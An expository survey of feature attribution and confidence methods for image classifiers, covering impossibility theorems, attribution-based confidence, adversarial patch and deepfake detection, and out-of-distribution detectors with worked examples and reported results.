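Real networks can be less orderly. A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "ladybug" with 46% confidence, and a small set of its pixels was sufficient for that label. When Kelly and Chockler added a few more of the photograph's pixels to the set, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. In a photograph of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels was sufficient, but with only 4% confidence. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary, since removing it changed the label to "toilet seat". That larger set alone gave 76% confidence, more than the 60% for the whole photograph.

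Adding genuine evidence can therefore lower a score or change the label. Deletion and insertion curves don't show this because they remove or add pixels in a single order and then average the scores. A heat map can't show it either, since it gives each pixel one number regardless of which other pixels are visible. Kelly and Chockler's program finds approximate sets in about six seconds per photograph with a ResNet-50, but the sets still depend on the masking colour.

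### A limit on attributions that add up

These experiments show that some maps fail and some tests are unreliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about attributions that are complete (they add up to the change in the output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have for its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP values have both properties.

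Suppose a user wants to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score. A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare three models:

- Model A is f(x) = x. Its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising.
- Model B is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Its output rises to 1.5, falls back to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling.
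- Model C is 2x up to x = 0.5 and constant at 1 after that.

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for each. But making the pixel slightly brighter from there raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so nobody can tell the models apart from the attribution. A pixel can also get an attribution of zero when brightening it would raise the output. This happens in a model whose output falls from 0 to −0.5, then climbs back to 0 at x = 1 and is still rising there.

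The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, it gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among models that behave in the second way. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a user who relies only on the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

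The proof assumes that the baseline sometimes lies outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models are too limited to meet it, and attributions do reveal their behaviour.

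The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or the size of the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. So did three simpler methods that the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME. On tables of data with few features, these simpler methods sometimes did much better.

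A single pixel is a hard test because changing it usually has almost no effect on the output, and people rarely use heat maps to ask about one pixel. The theorem also applies to groups of pixels, so larger regions can have the same problem, but the experiments don't show how often it arises with superpixels. The attributions are still a valid way to divide up the change in the output from the baseline to the image. The theorem only rules out using them, without further information, to predict the effect of small changes near the image. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the correct prediction.

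*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, models that predict equally well can rely on different features. No ranking that orders every pair of features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across models. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so a map from someone with an interest in the result needs independent checking.

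Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether small changes to a pixel affect the output, a user can try n random values within the range. If there is an effect, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L · δ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the pixel may move, ε is the smallest effect that matters and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, because a random try has to get all of them right at once. For a watermark of ten pixels, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to reach 90%. Someone who already suspects a particular watermark can start with a much cheaper experiment, the cut-and-paste test that Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the source tag.

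## A sailing boat with a banana sticker: attribution-based confidence

In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) show a photograph that a network correctly labels as a yawl, a sailing boat with two masts. They then add an adversarial patch, a sticker-like picture designed to push the network towards one particular label whatever else the photograph contains, and the label changes to "banana". When they mask the pixels with the highest attributions for "banana", most of which lie on the patch, the label often goes back to "yawl". Masking the highest-attribution pixels in the clean photograph leaves its label unchanged.

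The deletion tests in the previous section mask pixels to check whether a heat map is faithful. Attribution-based confidence (ABC) takes the attributions as given and measures confidence in the prediction by how often the label stays the same after masking. It needs no training data and no labelled images for calibration, so someone who has only the trained network can use it.

### Masking pixels in order

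Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) tried a simpler rule in an earlier paper from the same group, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They computed integrated gradients from a black baseline, blackened the pixels with the largest positive attributions, and recorded how many they could mask before the label changed. They treated an image as suspect if its label changed early.

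They tested the rule with Inception v3 and three kinds of patch on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The banana patch fooled the network on 347 photographs, a toaster patch on 376 and a baseball patch on 747. They also used four standard attacks that make small changes all over the image. After masking the top 0.4% of pixels, they counted how many labels changed:

| Photographs | Labels changed |
|---|---|
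| Clean | 33% |
| FGSM attack, three strengths | 71–76% |
| PGD attack | 71% |
| DeepFool attack | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 97% |
| Toaster patch | 98.14% |
| Baseball patch | 99.20% |
| Banana patch | 99.71% |

The rule catches nearly every patch that worked, but it also flags a third of the clean photographs. If 10 of 1,000 photographs carried a successful patch, it would catch all ten and raise about 327 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. Even masking 0.1% of the pixels changed the labels of 18% of the clean photographs.

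The separation was weaker on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Masking the top 20% of attributions changed the labels of 19% of clean images and between 53% and 72% of attacked images. Patches are easier to detect than the other attacks because their evidence is concentrated in one place, and Jha and colleagues found small patches easier to detect than large ones. A larger patch is therefore more likely to escape this check, but people are also more likely to notice it.

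To avoid trying every combination of masked pixels, they assumed that masking more positive evidence can't restore a lost label. Real networks don't always behave this way. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, the label switched to "eft" and back as more pixels became visible.

### From an order to a lottery

ABC replaces the fixed order with random choices:

1. Compute the attribution Aⱼ of every feature j, such as a pixel, for the predicted label.
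2. Give each feature a probability in proportion to its attribution divided by its value xⱼ, ignoring signs: Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / (|A₁/x₁| + |A₂/x₂| + … + |Aₙ/xₙ|).
3. Make S copies of the image, changing feature j to its baseline value with probability Pⱼ.
4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

The third step doesn't specify how many features change in each copy. The program could draw one feature per copy, or it could decide separately for each feature, in which case several or none may change. Elsewhere in the paper, Jha and colleagues write that the program should change the selected feature to flip the label. Taken literally, this would make every successful change count against the prediction by design.

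Under both readings of the third step, too few pixels change in a photograph. The probabilities add up to one, so even with separate decisions only one feature changes per copy on average. If the attribution is spread over thousands of pixels, about 37% of the copies will be identical to the original, and most of the others will differ in one or two pixels. Such small changes would rarely alter a label. Since Jha and colleagues report low scores for attacked photographs, their program probably changed many more pixels than the formula implies, but they don't say how many. They also don't give the number of copies, S. With 100 copies, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05.

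### Why divide by the pixel's value?

The division by xⱼ comes from an argument about sensitivity, the rate at which the class score responds to a change in one feature. With a baseline of zero, the formula for integrated gradients reduces to

Aⱼ = xⱼ · (average gradient for feature j)

Differentiating this with the product rule gives two terms:

∂Aⱼ/∂xⱼ = Aⱼ/xⱼ + xⱼ · ∂(average gradient for feature j)/∂xⱼ

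Jha and colleagues drop the last term because they assume the attribution grows almost in proportion to the feature. Completeness requires the attributions to change by the same total as the score, so they take the change in Aⱼ as the change in the score. They conclude that the network's sensitivity to feature j is approximately Aⱼ/xⱼ.

This argument also leaves out the effect of feature j on the other features' attributions. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input has an attribution of 1/2, so the formula gives a sensitivity of 1/2. But the score changes at a rate of 1, because raising one input also raises the other's attribution.

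In a review published alongside the paper, a conference reviewer found the result suspicious for another reason (NeurIPS, 2019). Integrated gradients can give a feature a high attribution even when the score has levelled off and the gradient is zero. In the earlier example of a score that stops rising as bleeding increases, the input is 2 and its attribution is 1. The formula gives a sensitivity of 1/2, but the true sensitivity at that point is 0.

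The formula's value is still more useful here, because ABC makes large changes. Reducing the bleeding from 2 to 0 lowers the score by 1, an average slope of 1/2. The reviewer eventually decided that ABC doesn't need the theorem, since most people will accept that masking unimportant features is unlikely to change the label.

Dividing by xⱼ is harder to justify for a method that sets features to the baseline. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, Aⱼ/xⱼ is the pixel's weight. A bright pixel and a nearly black one with equal weights are then equally likely to be chosen, though blackening the dark one barely affects the score. In this case, the attribution Aⱼ measures the effect of blackening the pixel, so sampling in proportion to |Aⱼ| seems a better match.

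The ratio is undefined for a completely black pixel because its value and attribution are both zero. A programmer could use the average gradient directly, but some copies would then have a black pixel replaced with black and automatically keep their label. This could considerably raise the scores of handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black.

### The same total, spread out or concentrated

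A network whose input has four regions, each with value 1 and baseline 0, shows what information ABC provides beyond the softmax probability. The class score is the sum of the regions' contributions, and the label stays the same as long as this score exceeds 3. The program masks or keeps each region independently of the others.

If the regions contribute 2, 2, 2 and 2, each has a 1/4 chance of being masked. The label survives the loss of two regions, which leaves a score of 4, but not the loss of three. The chance of losing three or four is

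4 · (1/4)³ · (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256

so the confidence is 243/256, or about 0.95.

If the contributions are 7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the total is still 8, but the program masks the largest contributor with probability 7/8. The classifier keeps its label only when the program doesn't mask that contributor, so the confidence is 1/8, or 0.125.

Suppose the threshold of 3 is the score of the only rival label. Softmax then gives the predicted label 99.3% in both cases, because it depends only on the total. A further case, with contributions of 1 each, leaves just enough evidence for the label:

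| Contributions | Softmax probability | ABC, separate decisions | ABC, one region per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 99.3% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 73.1% | 0.32 | 0 |

ABC drops when the evidence is concentrated and also when there is barely enough of it. The softmax score already indicates when there is barely enough evidence, so ABC adds information about concentration. The two readings of the algorithm agree when the evidence is concentrated but differ noticeably when there is barely enough of it.

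### Digits, letters and clothes

Jha and colleagues first tested ABC on images for which no answer could be right. They ran a digit classifier on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and notMNIST, which contains letters in various typefaces. ABC scored 70% of the ordinary digits above 0.85, but only 19% of the clothing pictures and 26% of the letters.

The scores clearly carry some information, but a cut-off of 0.85 would reject 30% of the ordinary digits and still accept about a fifth of the clothing pictures. Nearly all the rejected digits would be correctly labelled if the network was as accurate as typical digit classifiers.

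These percentages also limit the AUROC, which here is the chance that ABC ranks a random digit above a random picture of clothing. The ranking is always right when the digit is above the cut-off and the clothing is below it, which happens in 0.70 × 0.81 = 57% of pairs. It is always wrong when the digit is below the cut-off and the clothing is above it, which happens in 0.30 × 0.19 = 6% of pairs, so the AUROC must lie between 0.57 and 0.94. For letters, the same calculation gives a range of 0.52 to 0.92.

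The softmax probability falls inside that range. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it separated digits from notMNIST letters with an AUROC of 0.85, even though their network gave the letters an average probability of 92%. *OpenOOD* (2022), a comparison of 35 methods, reports an average of 0.915 for softmax on notMNIST and FashionMNIST. The distance to similar training images reached 0.965, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of each category, reached 0.980. ABC was not among the 35 methods. These studies used different networks, but the 70%, 19% and 26% don't show that ABC beats the softmax probability, which every classifier already provides.

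Unlike ABC and softmax, distance-based methods need the training images, and they don't always perform better. On small colour photographs, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.665 for similar but unfamiliar images, against 0.869 for softmax. A confidence score's success with handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on photographs.

Rotated digits were a different kind of test because the network could still classify them correctly. Jha and colleagues found that both accuracy and average ABC fell as the rotation increased from 0 to 50 degrees. They also tested randomly rotated digits over black-and-white background pictures, and published examples in which ABC was lower for digits that are hard to read.

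A falling average is only weak evidence that the score can pick out individual errors. A score that measured only the angle of the digit would also fall with accuracy, but it wouldn't show which of two digits turned by 50 degrees the network had misread. To test whether the score can pick out errors, the researchers would have had to compare the scores of right and wrong predictions at the same angle.

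### Attacks, patches and a choice of attributions

Jha and colleagues tested ABC against the same four attacks on ImageNet, and against the banana, toaster and baseball patches on 1,000 photographs. They graph the distribution of scores, which are low for most of the attacked images. They don't give a detection rate or the share of clean photographs that a given cut-off would reject.

The detection rates of more than 98% for patches come from the earlier rule, which masks pixels in order. The project poster *Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019) presents them under the name ABC, so a reader could easily take them for results of the sampling method. The poster also gives the share of top attributions masked in the yawl pictures as 0.4%, while the paper's caption gives 4%. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.4% is about 200 pixels and 4% is about 2,000.

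The last experiment compared three ways of computing the attributions. On digits, letters and clothing, DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did slightly better than integrated gradients, and integrated gradients did better than plain gradients. That order makes sense for a method that changes features to a baseline, because a plain gradient describes only the effect of small changes. But the comparison didn't include randomly chosen pixels, so it doesn't show how much of ABC's performance depends on the attributions.

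This omission matters because unusual specks in an image can change a network's answer, whatever they cover. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) masked random pixels and found examples in which a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their labels although most of the content was still visible.

ABC may not separate these two effects. If the label changes from "banana" to "yawl", the program has probably removed the cause of the mistake, but a change to "jigsaw puzzle" suggests that the network is reacting to the black dots. ABC counts both as the same loss of confidence. To judge heat maps, Cohen and colleagues repaint the highest-ranked areas to match the network's second most likely label and count only changes to that label. A similar restriction might help ABC, though it is harder to choose the plausible label when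 the original prediction may be wrong.

Masking alone can't explain the earlier results for patches, because the researchers masked the same share of pixels in clean photographs and far fewer labels changed. The results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner may have a simpler explanation. Both attacks search for very small changes that alter the label, so their images tend to lie just past the point where the network's label changes, and random disturbances might push many of them back.

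### What the reviewers wanted to see

The reviewer who questioned the theorem asked for the AUROC for detecting *misclassified* images, which is the usual way to test a confidence score. Another possible test was to withhold the classifier's least confident answers and measure how much more accurate the remaining ones were. Distribution graphs alone don't allow a clear comparison with other methods.

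The reviewers also wanted a comparison with calibrated softmax probabilities. Jha and colleagues added one for digits rotated by 50 degrees, but one reviewer thought the calibrated probabilities also dropped for unfamiliar images and couldn't tell whether ABC did better. The reviewer also doubted that avoiding calibration was much of an advantage, since developers nearly always have a validation set. However, a customer who buys a trained network may not have one.

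Another reviewer proposed starting with a model whose correct confidence is known. A researcher could train a simple classifier whose calibration is easy to control, then check whether ABC's scores match the known confidence. This would directly test what the scores mean. It would also help with the ambiguous third step, because masking different numbers of pixels would give different scores, and the researcher could see which, if any, were correct.

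Both reviewers recommended acceptance, one of them only marginally. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a good contribution but asked for a closer analysis of ABC's errors. The reviewers valued the idea of rating a prediction by how easily it changes, which later work gives some support. *RAT* (2025) measures confidence by the robust radius, or how far an image can change before its label changes. All the scores it compares become worse at finding errors when the softmax probability is high, but the robust radius declines less than the others. Stability can therefore help find confident mistakes, where softmax is least useful. But *RAT* measures stability differently from ABC, so its result doesn't show that sampling by attribution has the same advantage.

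Researchers now compare new confidence scores with many more alternatives than they did in 2019. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares scores based on altered images with the softmax probability before and after temperature scaling, the highest class score, the entropy of the probabilities and several others. For some networks it adds the Mahalanobis distance, groups of classifiers trained to vote, or the average prediction over shifted and flipped copies of the image. Its main measure is the one the reviewer asked for, the AUROC for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

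### Right but fragile, wrong but stable

Even a perfect implementation of ABC would measure how stable a label is under masking, not whether it is correct. The contributions 7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 could describe the banana patch or a ladybug on a large leaf, where a few red pixels supply most of the evidence. Both images would score 0.125, although the network labels only the ladybug correctly.

Early diabetic retinopathy is a similar case. When the disease is mild, the only signs may be a few tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A network that found them and gave the correct grade would tend to get a low ABC score, because masking the bulges leaves what looks like a healthy eye. Sending such cases to a doctor may be sensible, but the doctor shouldn't take the low score to mean that the network is probably wrong.

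A wrong label can be stable in the same way. The classifier that recognised wolves by snow would label a husky in a snowy field "wolf", based on snow that covers half the photograph. Masking some of the snow leaves plenty, much as in the example with four equal contributions, so ABC could give the wrong label a score near 0.95. A shortcut that occupies a small part of the image is easier to catch. If a network recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner, masking the tag will change the label and lower the score, even though "horse" is correct.

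Jha and colleagues expect that wrong decisions on attacked and unfamiliar images will often depend on a small set of features. Adversarial patches concentrate the evidence in this way, but an attacker who knows about ABC doesn't have to. A NeurIPS reviewer warned that such an attacker could produce adversarial examples with high confidence scores. Jha and colleagues accept that people can attack attributions as well as labels, but argue that fooling both at once is harder. Their experiments used attacks aimed only at the label, so the results don't show how much harder it is to fool both.

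### A guard for an autonomous vehicle

Jha and colleagues hoped that other software could use a low ABC score to override a network in a vehicle or a medical system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) considered this use in a report for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They were writing templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their design surrounds a machine-learning component with guards that can trigger a safe response, such as stopping the vehicle, and they assessed ABC as a possible guard.

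They liked that ABC treats the network as a black box, produces values that correspond to probabilities, and needs no further calibration after retraining. However, ABC isn't entirely black-box if it uses integrated gradients, which require the network's weights. The score is the probability that an altered copy of the image keeps its label, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such predictions are correct. Engineers would therefore still have to find a suitable cut-off for each network.

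Retraining could shift that cut-off. In their earlier paper, Jha and colleagues cite evidence that training on adversarial examples concentrates a network's attributions on fewer features. A network trained this way might therefore get lower ABC scores even though it is more resistant to attack.

Bloomfield and colleagues also call ABC a conservative estimate because, if the attributions are accurate, masking the important features more often should give a lower score than masking all features equally often. That holds for the contributions 7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where equal probabilities raise the confidence from 0.125 to 0.75. But it can fail when a feature counts strongly against the label. With contributions of 4, 4, 4 and −8 and the same threshold of 3, ABC gives 0.70 and equal probabilities give 0.56. ABC ignores the signs of the attributions, so it often masks the evidence against the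 label, which makes the label more secure. The earlier rule masked only features with positive attributions, so it didn't have this problem.

Bloomfield and colleagues discuss two measures of how well a cut-off works for a guard of this kind. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the network labels wrongly with confidence above the cut-off, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it labels correctly with confidence above the cut-off. A vehicle that stopped at every doubt would have a remaining error rate of zero but would never reach its destination. At a cut-off of 0.85, ABC's remaining accuracy rate on ordinary digits is at most 70%. Jha and colleagues don't report the remaining error rate.

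Bloomfield and colleagues were more doubtful about unfamiliar images. An out-of-distribution image may lie in a region where the network's answer is stable, so ABC will be high. It may also get the same label as the baseline. Suppose a vehicle's network labels a completely black image "tunnel", and a camera fault produces a picture that it also labels "tunnel". Masking pixels makes the faulty picture more like the black image, so the label is unlikely to change and the score may be high. They concluded that a system using ABC would probably still need a separate environmental guard to check whether the vehicle is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

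## Deepfake videos and unfamiliar images: other ways to judge a prediction from its attributions

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or altered someone's face. In *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric* (2020), Fernandes, Raj and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop ABC, tried to detect such videos with it. ABC is the share of altered copies of an image that a network labels the same as the original. They trained their network only on genuine videos, to name the people in them, and expected its answers to be less stable when the face was fake.

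They took genuine videos from two research collections, COHFACE and VidTIMIT, and from YouTube clips of celebrities. For COHFACE and YouTube, they made the fakes on a commercial website that combines an original video with a donor video. Each fake requires at least 300 minutes of paid processing time. The VidTIMIT fakes came from earlier research and were made with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones.

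The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on VGGFace2, a large collection of faces. Fernandes and colleagues trained it further on the first 80% of the genuine faces, then computed ABC for the remaining 20% and for the fakes. The genuine faces scored above 0.94, and Fernandes and colleagues used 0.94 as the threshold for calling a video original. In their 60 published examples, the network names every person correctly and the scores range from 0.95 to 1.

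For the fakes, they report only "low ABC values" and graphs of the score distributions. They give no detection rate and compare ABC with no other detector, not even the network's own softmax probability. They mention an average validation accuracy above 96%, but this probably refers to naming people, not spotting fakes.

### Fake or merely unfamiliar?

The high scores for genuine faces mean less if the last 20% of the faces came from the end of the same recordings, because the network had then already seen nearly identical frames. A fair test would also need new recordings of the same people, made in different light or with a different camera. If those scored below 0.94 too, the method would be detecting unfamiliar images rather than fakes.

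Genuine videos of strangers raise the same problem. The network has no correct name for a stranger, so its answer may be unstable even though nobody has altered the video. The method is therefore better suited to a bank checking a video call from a known customer than to a newspaper checking a clip of an unknown person.

The website's fakes have little in common with today's generated video. They date from 2019 and start from real recordings, whereas current generators can produce a whole scene from a written description, including people who don't exist. The method also scores one cropped face at a time, so it doesn't use movement, sound or the rest of the picture.

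### Measuring how widely attributions are spread

ABC uses attributions only to decide which pixels to alter, then checks whether the label changes. Other detectors compute a statistic directly from the attributions.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, designed one for adversarial examples. It starts with leave-one-out attributions, which are occlusion applied to single input numbers. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted label and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with input i set to zero, then

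φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎)

They noticed that these values were more widely spread for attacked images than for clean ones. They measured the spread with the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the middle half of the attributions lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the range is 0.4. They suggest that attacks push an image into an unstable region, where masking any one of many pixels shifts the probability.

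The interquartile range and ABC can disagree about an image. If one pixel has an attribution of 0.9 and all the others have 0, the interquartile range is zero, but ABC can mask only that pixel and may well give a low score. The interquartile range could therefore miss a small adversarial patch, and Yang and colleagues' main comparison includes no patches.

Some attacks make the network very confident of the wrong label, and then the attributions for the final answer no longer give them away. Yang and colleagues found that the middle layers still contained signs of uncertainty. Their full method, ML-LOO, works as follows:

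1. Set each input number to zero in turn and run the network.
2. Record the change in the output and in chosen units of the middle layers.
3. Compute the interquartile range of the changes for each unit.
4. Combine the ranges with a logistic regression trained to separate clean images from attacked ones.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on handwritten digits. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.999 across six attacks. The best competing method, which uses the arrangement of an image's neighbours in the hidden layers, scored between 0.970 and 0.990.

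A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. For a different network on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO reached an AUROC of 0.958 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it caught only 7% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images. Catching 88% meant flagging 10% of clean images.

Unlike ABC, ML-LOO also needs examples of attacks. Yang and colleagues trained the regression on 1,000 attacked images and their clean originals, and in the main comparison the test images came from the same attack. They report that the method also transfers to other attacks. The number of model runs it needs grows with the size of the image. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 input numbers and takes about that many runs, while a photograph 224 pixels wide would take about 150,000.

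### Too few zeros

In *GAIA*, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar images instead of attacks. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each number in the network's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. Many of these gradients were exactly zero on familiar images, but far fewer were on unfamiliar ones.

In a ReLU network, a feature's gradient is zero when inactive units block every path from the feature to the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can assign no importance to most features of a familiar object, but assigns some importance to nearly everything in an unfamiliar image.

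The version of their method that counts zeros, GAIA-Z, has three steps:

1. Compute the gradients for the predicted label.
2. For each channel, find the share of gradients that are not zero.
3. Square these shares, add them up and take the square root. A high result means that the image is probably unfamiliar.

Suppose a network has two channels with four positions each. A familiar image with one nonzero gradient in the first channel and two in the second scores √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56. An unfamiliar image with three nonzero gradients in the first channel and four in the second scores √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25.

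The other version, GAIA-A, starts from the average gradient of each channel, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight. These averages include more extreme values when the image is unfamiliar. GAIA-A combines the gradients for all labels and divides by the square root of a similar average from the last layer, which better separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

Chen and colleagues set each threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Lower is better:

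| Familiar images | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best rival | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% | 77.0% |

The CIFAR figures are for a ResNet-34. The best competing methods, ASH and ReAct, modify the activations of a late layer before computing a score. ASH did best on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues object that it needs careful tuning and GAIA needs none, but choosing layers is a kind of tuning too. The ImageNet result for GAIA-A uses only the last of the network's four blocks, and using all four raises the figure from 37.4% to 42.4%.

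They also say that GAIA does worse on vision transformers because of how these networks encode position. Another likely reason is that many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function, which rarely produces exact zeros.

### Scores that need no attributions

The obvious alternative to all these methods is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network gives its predicted label. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that its main weakness is reducing everything the network computed to one number. The last layer of a standard vision transformer receives 768 features. Near any given image, the softmax probability responds to small changes in only one direction of this 768-dimensional space.

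The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, uses some of the missing information by going back to the training images. For each category, it first discards the images that lie in sparse regions, since they may be outliers. It then computes

trust score = distance to the nearest other category / distance to the predicted category

If a new image is 6 units from the nearest other category and 2 from the predicted one, the score is 3. If the distances are reversed, the score is 1/3, a warning that the label may be wrong. The distances can be computed from the raw image or from any layer of the network.

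On tabular data with few features, the trust score identified the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence did. On images, it did little or no better, and Jiang and colleagues call their CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Their theorem shows only that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which can itself be wrong when categories overlap.

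Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, judge a prediction from the labels suggested by the activity in each of the network's layers. Their method compresses each layer's activity, sorts the results into clusters and uses the training images to work out which labels go with each cluster. This produces a separate estimate of the label probabilities for each layer. The confidence score is the cosine similarity between these estimates and the typical ones for the predicted label. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

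Suppose a network classifies images as either cats or dogs. For a typical dog, a middle layer gives "dog" 80% and the last layer gives it 90%. For an attacked photograph of a cat, the middle layer might give "dog" 10% and the last layer 90%. The softmax probability is the same for both images, but the similarity to the typical dog falls from 1 to about 0.69. ML-LOO uses the same disagreement between layers but requires much more computation.

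### Three tasks with different winners

Capelli and colleagues tested the same scores on mistakes, unfamiliar images and attacks, which many studies examine separately. They included feature squeezing, which simplifies the image in several ways, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing out noise, and measures how much the output changes. These are the AUROCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

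| Task | Softmax probability | Multi-layer score | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar images: scenes | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar images: house numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| PGD attack | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The softmax probability is hard to outperform at detecting ordinary mistakes. It also detects the Carlini–Wagner attack, because with the settings used here the attack stops as soon as the wrong label is slightly ahead. PGD continues until the network is confident of the wrong label, so the softmax probability is close to chance at detecting it.

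None of these scores would be safe to rely on alone. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, the multi-layer score still accepts 55% of the mistakes, 40% of the unfamiliar scenes and 53% of the PGD images. The softmax probability accepts 57%, 49% and 71%, respectively.

Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar images can improve it greatly or make it worse. Capelli and colleagues trained a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar scenes, and it separated such scenes from familiar images almost perfectly (0.99). When they trained it on house numbers instead, it scored 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

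Shin and Kim looked more closely at ordinary mistakes, using ImageNet classifiers on corrupted photographs, drawings and other difficult images. They compared 19 existing scores with their own, CANARY, which supplements the softmax probability. CANARY takes the features that enter the last layer, removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, and measures how far the rest lies from training images of the predicted category. The removed directions mostly separate the categories, which the softmax probability already reflects.

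CANARY raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a strong vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for a weaker convolutional network. But it did at least as well as the softmax probability in 379 of 385 tests, while the trust score did so in only 17. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch a mistake on an image that looks typical of the wrong category.

The best method for detecting unfamiliar images depends on how the classifier was trained. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained from scratch on a dataset with similar ones pretrained on a much larger collection. GAIA-Z was among the best methods for a CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, with an average AUROC of 0.886, but it reached only 0.640 for a pretrained one. On ImageNet, GAIA-A fell from 0.879 for the classifier trained from scratch to 0.474 for the pretrained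 one, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their explanation is that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities GAIA detects. Methods that learn what familiar images have in common did better on most pretrained networks. Their own method, GradPCA, computes the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights rather than pixels or feature maps, so it isn't an attribution method. It measures what share of this gradient's length lies in the directions typical of the training categories. If the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first direction is typical, the score is 3/5. GradPCA had the best result on the pretrained ImageNet network, 0.821, or 0.855 when combined with another method. On the network trained from scratch, it reached 0.902, behind DICE, which ignores the less important weights of the last layer, at 0.917. Many developers now start from pretrained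 models, so GAIA's early results are a poor guide to how well it would work for them.

None of these three recent comparisons includes ABC. Capelli and colleagues cite it among the detectors that alter the image, but test feature squeezing instead. Feature squeezing is the most similar method with results on all three tasks, and it shows that watching the output of altered copies can reveal attacks. But it simplifies the whole image without using attributions, so its success doesn't show that choosing pixels by attribution helps. It is also slow, adding about 180 times the network's normal running time for the vision transformer, while the multi-layer score roughly doubles the running time.

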